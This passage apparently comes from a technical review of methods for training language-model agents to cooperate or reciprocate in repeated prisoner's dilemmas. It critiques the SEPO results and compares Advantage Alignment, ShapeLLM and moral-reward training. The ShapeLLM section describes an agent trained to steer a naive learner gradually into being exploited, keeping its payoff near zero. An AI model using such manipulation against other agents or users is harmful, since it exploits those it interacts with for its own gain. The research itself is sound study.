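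Using fewer attempts makes each comparison noisier. *SocialRL* also proves that using the group's own average introduces an error inversely proportional to the number of attempts. A tenfold higher learning rate then makes each of these rough estimates change the model more.

The comparison with other published results also needs correcting. Arumugam and colleagues call their normalized relative advantage for this game directly comparable with the scores Duan and colleagues report in *GTBench*, saying that both use the same definition and opponents, but the opponents differ. *GTBench* pairs the models with tit-for-tat and a player who moves at random. Its prompt describes the outcomes as years in prison, doesn't state the number of rounds, and includes a general instruction to make decisions "to beat the user", which gives a model a reason to defect even where cooperation would earn it more.

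### What the results still support

Qwen became much harder to exploit. Its exploit score fell by three-quarters, too large a change for any of these discrepancies to explain. Its safety score rose by 11.3 points, 9 of which came from the lower exploit score. Arumugam and colleagues describe the rise in safety as a sevenfold improvement, but both safety scores are negative, so their ratio has no clear meaning.

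An agent could lower that score just by learning to defect more, so its payoff is better evidence of reciprocity. The payoff rose from 1.641 to 2.379 against partners who mostly reciprocate. The table compares this with what three fixed strategies would earn against the same pool, assuming that Mixed cooperates at random half the time.

| Player | Payoff against the training pool |
| --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.79 |
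| AlwaysCooperate | 2.63 |
| Qwen, after SEPO | 2.38 |
| AlwaysDefect | 2.0–2.2 |

The range for AlwaysDefect depends on whether generous tit-for-tat forgives a tenth or a third of defections. On these assumptions, the final Qwen model earned more than constant defection would have, so it must have sustained some cooperation, but it earned much less than tit-for-tat would have. Gemma's payoff was between 2.72 and 2.75 at every stage, close to tit-for-tat's.

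The penalties' contribution to Qwen's improvement is less certain. Half of the fall in its exploit score, from 5.000 to 3.125, had already happened after SFT. Qwen was most exploitable before SFT, which contradicts the abstract's general description of SEPO as correcting "over-cooperative behavior introduced by SFT", at least for this model and game. The SFT model also gave away five rounds per match, while a perfect imitator of its demonstrations would give away 1.4, so it seems to have been over-cooperative because it hadn't fully learned from the demonstrations.

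The other half of the fall came during reinforcement learning, but the study has no version trained with GRPO on payoff alone. It therefore lacks the comparison needed to support its conclusion that SEPO reaches equilibria "unreachable by reward-only RL." The training pool includes grim trigger and Mixed, from which a model rewarded only for its own points could have learned to stop cooperating with a partner who keeps defecting.

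The paper also lists payoff against unfamiliar opponents among its measures but doesn't report it for this game. All the reported opponents come from the pools SEPO used for its reward. The study used only one set of random seeds, so it can't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

The averages also aren't enough to identify which reciprocal strategy Qwen learned, if it learned one. Identifying it would require Qwen's moves after an opponent's single early defection, its moves against AlwaysCooperate, and its cooperation rate in round eight.

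## Training methods that produce reciprocity, and one that can produce exploitation

SEPO's penalties strongly discourage a model from giving in to a defector, but they don't clearly favor tit-for-tat over constant defection. Other researchers have tried to train reciprocity more directly. One method, opponent shaping, credits an agent's moves for their effect on what the partner does or learns. Another changes the reward, for example by deducting points when the agent defects on a cooperator. Opponent shaping has produced agents that play much like tit-for-tat, but one version has also produced an agent that takes nearly everything from its partner.

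### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

A naive learner improves its score assuming that its partner won't change. Foerster and colleagues proposed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which an agent predicts its partner's next update and looks for weights that will score well after it. In self-play, small networks using LOLA learned tit-for-tat.

LOLA is impractical for language models. Piche and colleagues point out that the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of weights. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adds that LOLA requires the agent to know the partner's learning rule and considers only the effect on the partner's next update.

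Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a method that needs much less computation. Instead of simulating the partner's update, they assume that the more points the partner expects to follow a move, the more often it chooses that move. Those points depend on how the agent will respond, so an agent that treats its partner well after a good round and badly after a bad one makes helpful moves more attractive to the partner. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, LOLA's update has a similar form.

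To decide how strongly to reinforce a move, Advantage Alignment adds a second term to its advantage:

credit in round t = A(t) + β · d · B(t) · [d · A(t − 1) + d² · A(t − 2) + …]

Here A is the agent's advantage, B is the partner's, d is the discount for each round of delay, and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum in brackets measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far, with recent rounds counting most. The added term favors moves that help the partner if the game has gone well, and moves that hurt the partner if it has gone badly.

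Suppose it is round two, β is 0.5 and d is 0.9. The agent's advantage is −1 if it cooperates now and +1 if it defects. The partner's advantage is +2 if the agent cooperates and −2 if the agent defects. In round one, the agent's advantage was +2 if the partner cooperated and −2 if the partner defected.

| Partner in round one | Agent in round two | Agent's advantage | Added term | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
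| Defected | Cooperates | −1 | 0.45 × 2 × (−1.8) = −1.62 | −2.62 |
| Defected | Defects | +1 | 0.45 × (−2) × (−1.8) = +1.62 | +2.62 |
| Cooperated | Cooperates | −1 | 0.45 × 2 × 1.8 = +1.62 | +0.62 |
| Cooperated | Defects | +1 | 0.45 × (−2) × 1.8 = −1.62 | −0.62 |

Without the added term, training would reinforce defection whatever the partner had done. If β is large enough, the term makes training reinforce defection more strongly than cooperation after the partner defects, and cooperation more strongly than defection after the partner cooperates. Below about 0.31, defection would still get more credit in the last two rows.

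The sum in brackets depends on the agent's own results, which in the prisoner's dilemma are closely linked to the partner's moves. A player gets 3 or 5 points if the partner cooperates and 1 or 0 if the partner defects. If the average is between 1 and 3 points, a round is better than average exactly when the partner cooperated. If the latest round also dominates the sum, the added term favors the same move as tit-for-tat after each of the four possible outcomes.

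If two agents defect in nearly every round, their advantages are close to zero, so the Advantage Alignment term, which multiplies those advantages, is also close to zero. Duque and colleagues prove more generally that the term contributes nothing at a Nash equilibrium. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, so Advantage Alignment has to establish cooperation before the agents settle into defection.

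In experiments with small networks playing 16-round games, the method produced agents whose responses to each outcome closely resembled tit-for-tat's, on average over ten runs. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two players, which replaces the partner's advantage with the sum of the other players' advantages.

### Adapting the method to language models

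The original method calculates advantages from scores predicted by an additional network. Such networks have often been unreliable in language-model training, so Piche and colleagues compare complete games instead. They start several games from the same random seed, which fixes chance events such as the hands in Trust-and-Split, so that differences in score come from the players' choices. The prisoner's dilemma has no chance events, so the shared seed makes no difference there.

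The agents train in self-play, but in half of the games the partner comes from a buffer of earlier versions. These older partners should keep an agent from learning a strategy that works only against its current self. They take little storage because each version is a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to an unchanged model. The buffer can't explain the later cooperation, since it made no difference to agents trained without the added term.

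The researchers set β, the strength of the added term, to the smallest of 0.5, 1 and 2 that reliably led away from greedy play. This was 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma and 2 for Trust-and-Split. If β is too large, agents can raise the added term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

### Results over ten rounds

In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs, agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 2.96 ± 0.10 points a round in self-play. Agents trained without the term that Advantage Alignment adds averaged 1.0. The Advantage Alignment agents also cooperated with AlwaysCooperate. Against AlwaysDefect, they lost the first round and then defected, as tit-for-tat would.

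Grim trigger would get the same scores in all three pairings, so a match that Piche and colleagues publish is better evidence of tit-for-tat. After its partner defected, the agent defected in round three, then cooperated in rounds four and five once the partner was cooperating again. Grim trigger would have kept defecting. But one match can't show how often the agents forgive. The evidence is also less clear in Split No-Comm, the negotiation game without messages. The first version of the paper described the strategy there as closer to grim trigger, while the revised version shows an agent that retaliates for two rounds and then cooperates again.

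Piche and colleagues also froze a trained agent and trained a new learner against it, rewarding the learner only for its own points. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano had both failed this kind of test in Trust-and-Split. Against the Advantage Alignment agent, the learner couldn't get ahead and learned to cooperate. The paper doesn't name the game, but it presents the result as a counterpart to the earlier Trust-and-Split tests, so the game was probably Trust-and-Split. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner could still gain by defecting in the last round. Over ten rounds against a true tit-for-tat player, this earns the learner 3.2 points a round and leaves the other player with 2.7.

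Each game was trained with eight random seeds, and some runs failed. In the prisoner's dilemma, one run became unstable. In Split No-Comm, two runs stayed at the score for constant defection and another drifted slightly below the maximum. In Trust-and-Split, two ended in constant defection. Piche and colleagues attribute the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model assigned to its answers when it generated them and those the training program calculated afterward. This made the updates worse, and the models began to break the required answer format. That seems like an engineering problem, although one would also expect runs to stay at constant defection if the added term had faded to zero.

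All the Advantage Alignment agents came from one model family, whereas the tests of ordinary training covered Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Advantage Alignment training also requires the partner's rewards, because its formula includes the partner's advantage. These are easy to get in self-play, where one program calculates both players' points, but a developer training with another organization's agent would have to guess what that agent was trying to maximize. The trained model doesn't need the partner's rewards when it plays.

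### Does the cooperation last through round ten?

The reported 2.96 is above the 2.8 points that two agents would average if they always defected in round ten and only then, but it leaves room for a good deal of last-round defection. Suppose each player defects in round ten with probability q, independently of the other, and both cooperate in all earlier rounds. Their average is then

3 − (q + q²)/10.

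A score of 2.96 corresponds to a q of about 31%, and a score of 2.86, the lowest reported, corresponds to a q of about 78%.

The formula for the credit doesn't settle the matter either. Piche and colleagues divide all payoffs by 5. If everyone in a group of games always cooperates, except that the agent defects in round ten of one game, the agent's advantage in that round is (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4, so ordinary training would reinforce the defection. The partner's advantage is (0 − 3)/5 = −0.6.

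Each move's advantage counts all later points, including the 2 extra points from the final defection, so the sum of the agent's earlier advantages is positive even though those rounds were no different from the ones in other games. With the published settings the sum is 1.45, so the added term is 0.45 × (−0.6) × 1.45 = −0.39, which reduces the defection's credit to about 0.01.

This near-balance disappears if last-round defection becomes more common. If 30% of players defect in round ten, the same calculation gives defection 0.22 more credit than cooperation, compared with 0.34 under ordinary training. By this estimate, Advantage Alignment slows the spread of last-round defection but doesn't reverse it. A model that has learned to respond to its partner's previous move, regardless of the round, might still cooperate to the end. Tit-for-tat therefore describes these agents' play fairly well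 before round ten, but the published scores don't show whether it also does in round ten.

### Shaping a partner into being exploited

Garcia Segura and colleagues used ShapeLLM, a different form of opponent shaping, to train an agent that exploits its partner. They paired a shaper with a naive learner, both based on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, and each model answered with a single letter.

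The two players play a series of five 20-round games. The naive learner updates its weights after every game to improve its score in a single game. The shaper updates only after all five, to increase its total over the 100 rounds. If a move by the shaper in the first game makes the learner more cooperative in the fourth, training credits that move with the points the shaper gains in the fourth. The shaper's prompt also lists how often each of the four outcomes has occurred in the series, while the learner sees only the previous round.

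ShapeLLM adapts two methods designed for smaller networks. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) used one agent to play and a second to steer it. SHAPER combined the two agents in a single network that kept its memory from one game to the next. ShapeLLM keeps that memory as text in the prompt, which a language model can use without changes to its architecture.

| Training and prompt | First player, points per round | Second player, points per round |
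| --- | --- | --- |
| Two naive learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Shaper and naive learner, payoffs shown in a table | 3.50 | 0.53 |
| Shaper with a higher reward for mutual cooperation, and naive learner | 5.88 | 2.86 |

To produce the scores in the second row, the shaper must have defected while the learner cooperated in at least 96% of rounds. The learner could have earned 1 point a round by always defecting, so training left it with a much worse strategy than the one two naive learners find.

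The shaper did this gradually. It cooperated often at first, reduced its cooperation sharply, held it for a while at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. By the end, the learner may have tried defection too rarely to discover that it gave a higher payoff. Another experiment fits this explanation. When a change in the prompt made both players cooperate almost all the time from the start, play in some runs didn't change until Garcia Segura and colleagues added a bonus for trying both moves.

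The shaper averaged at least 3.95 points against each of three learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, although it had to keep cooperating for longer with the less cooperative ones. The researchers produced these different starting rates by changing the letters that stood for the moves.

Another experiment tested whether the shaper's additional information alone could explain its success. One of two naive learners received a count of the outcomes so far in the current game, and both still ended up defecting. But the count restarted with every game, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the shaper's memory across games from the effect of its goal of a high total over the whole series.

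The last row of the table shows that shaping can also lead a self-interested learner to cooperate. Here the shaper received 6 points instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, while the learner's payoffs stayed the same. The two players defected without shaping but cooperated in nearly every round with it. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding the shaper for both players' points instead, but in that game the equilibrium is for the shaper to cooperate and the learner to defect.

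The difference from Advantage Alignment may come as much from the partner as from the method. In self-play with Advantage Alignment, both agents learn to retaliate, which limits how much either can exploit the other. ShapeLLM's naive learner doesn't try to influence the shaper. The experiments don't test whether two shapers training together would deter each other. A partner with fixed weights that played tit-for-tat couldn't be manipulated this way. With these payoffs, it could never finish a game more than 4 points behind, or 0.2 points a round over 20 rounds.

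### Rewarding a moral rule

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) changed the reward rather than how training assigns credit. They used the same small Gemma model and the same payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and trained it mainly against tit-for-tat. The prompt reported only the previous round and called the moves action1 and action2.

They compared the game's own points with three other rewards. The deontological reward enforces the rule "do not defect against an opponent who previously cooperated". The utilitarian reward is both players' total points, and the combined reward adds the rule to the agent's own points. The table's last two columns show which move earns more if only the current round's reward counts.

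| Reward | Formula | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game | Own points | Defect | Defect |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | Cooperate | No difference |
| Utilitarian | Own points + partner's points | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Combined | Own points, minus 3 for defecting after the partner cooperated | Cooperate | Defect |

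Only the combined reward favors tit-for-tat's response both after the opponent cooperates and after it defects. An agent with the deontological reward loses nothing by always cooperating, and the utilitarian reward penalizes retaliation.

The training seems to have counted only the current round. With the game reward, the model learned to defect against tit-for-tat, earning about 1 point a round when it could have earned about 3 by cooperating. AlwaysDefect isn't a best reply to tit-for-tat in a repeated game long enough for retaliation to matter, although Tennant and colleagues describe the model's defection as a Nash equilibrium. The training library may be responsible. Garcia Segura and colleagues used the same library and mention that its standard version handles only one-step problems. If Tennant and colleagues used that version, tit-for-tat's retaliation never reduced the credit for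 the defection that provoked it.

After training the models, the researchers tested them against a player that moved at random. The utilitarian model cooperated almost all the time, whatever its opponent had just done. The deontological model almost never defected after its opponent cooperated, and mostly defected after its opponent defected. This looks like tit-for-tat, but the reward can't explain the retaliation, because both moves earn the same reward after an opponent defects.

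The model trained on the combined reward learned not to defect on cooperators, but it cooperated in only about half of its moves. Two tit-for-tat players would also cooperate half the time if they started from a random previous round, as matches did in training. Some pairs would keep cooperating, some would keep defecting, and the rest would take turns defecting. The result fits what the combined reward should teach, though the overall rate alone doesn't show that the model learned it.

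Training two models together gave similar results for the game and deontological rewards, and slightly more defection for the other two rewards. In another experiment, Tennant and colleagues trained a model on the game reward for 500 steps and then on a moral reward for 500 more. The moral training partly undid the selfish strategy, and in later tests these models played much like those trained only on moral rewards.

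### What carried over to other games

Tennant and colleagues also tested the models on four other two-player games, with the moves renamed action3 and action4. The deontological model still followed its rule. The utilitarian model did worse, especially in a game where each player gets 4 points if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. It kept cooperating there, so it had learned to choose cooperation rather than to maximize the players' total points.

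Even the successful transfer may partly reflect habits about the labels and order of the moves. When the researchers swapped the meanings of action1 and action2, the models kept choosing the labels they had learned to prefer, so the selfish model appeared highly moral and the morally trained ones appeared worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table also made the selfish model seem more cooperative. In the main transfer tests, the cooperative move, action3, came first in the table, just as action1 had in training. A model could therefore do well in several of the games by continuing to choose the move listed first.

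This early study trained a small model on a single game with one round of history. A larger model trained on varied labels and payoffs might learn the rule itself, but these results can't show whether it would.

### What each method needs to know

The methods require different information about the partner, which affects where a developer could use them.

| Method | What training reinforces | Information about the partner | Result in the prisoner's dilemma |
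| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advantage Alignment | Own points, plus helping or hurting the partner depending on past results | Its rewards | Reciprocity much like tit-for-tat |
| ShapeLLM | Own points across several of the partner's updates | Its moves while it learns | Exploitation of a naive learner |
| Deontological reward | Not defecting after cooperation | Its previous move | Cooperation after cooperation, with no incentive to retaliate |
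| Utilitarian reward | Both players' points | Its points | Unconditional cooperation |
| Combined reward | Own points, and not defecting after cooperation | Its previous move | Probably reciprocity |

Of these methods, ShapeLLM requires the least from the other agent, because it uses only that agent's visible moves and doesn't need its rewards, weights or learning rule. An agent that keeps learning from its interactions could therefore be exploited in this way by another agent that sees only its moves.

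The combined reward would be the easiest to adapt to the eight-round game. With the usual payoffs, defecting gains at most 2 points in a round, so a penalty of 3 makes cooperation the better move after a partner has cooperated, even in round eight. But if training also counts later rounds, as it should in a repeated game, the agent would still need to learn retaliation from some partners that keep defecting, like AlwaysDefect in SEPO's exploit pool.
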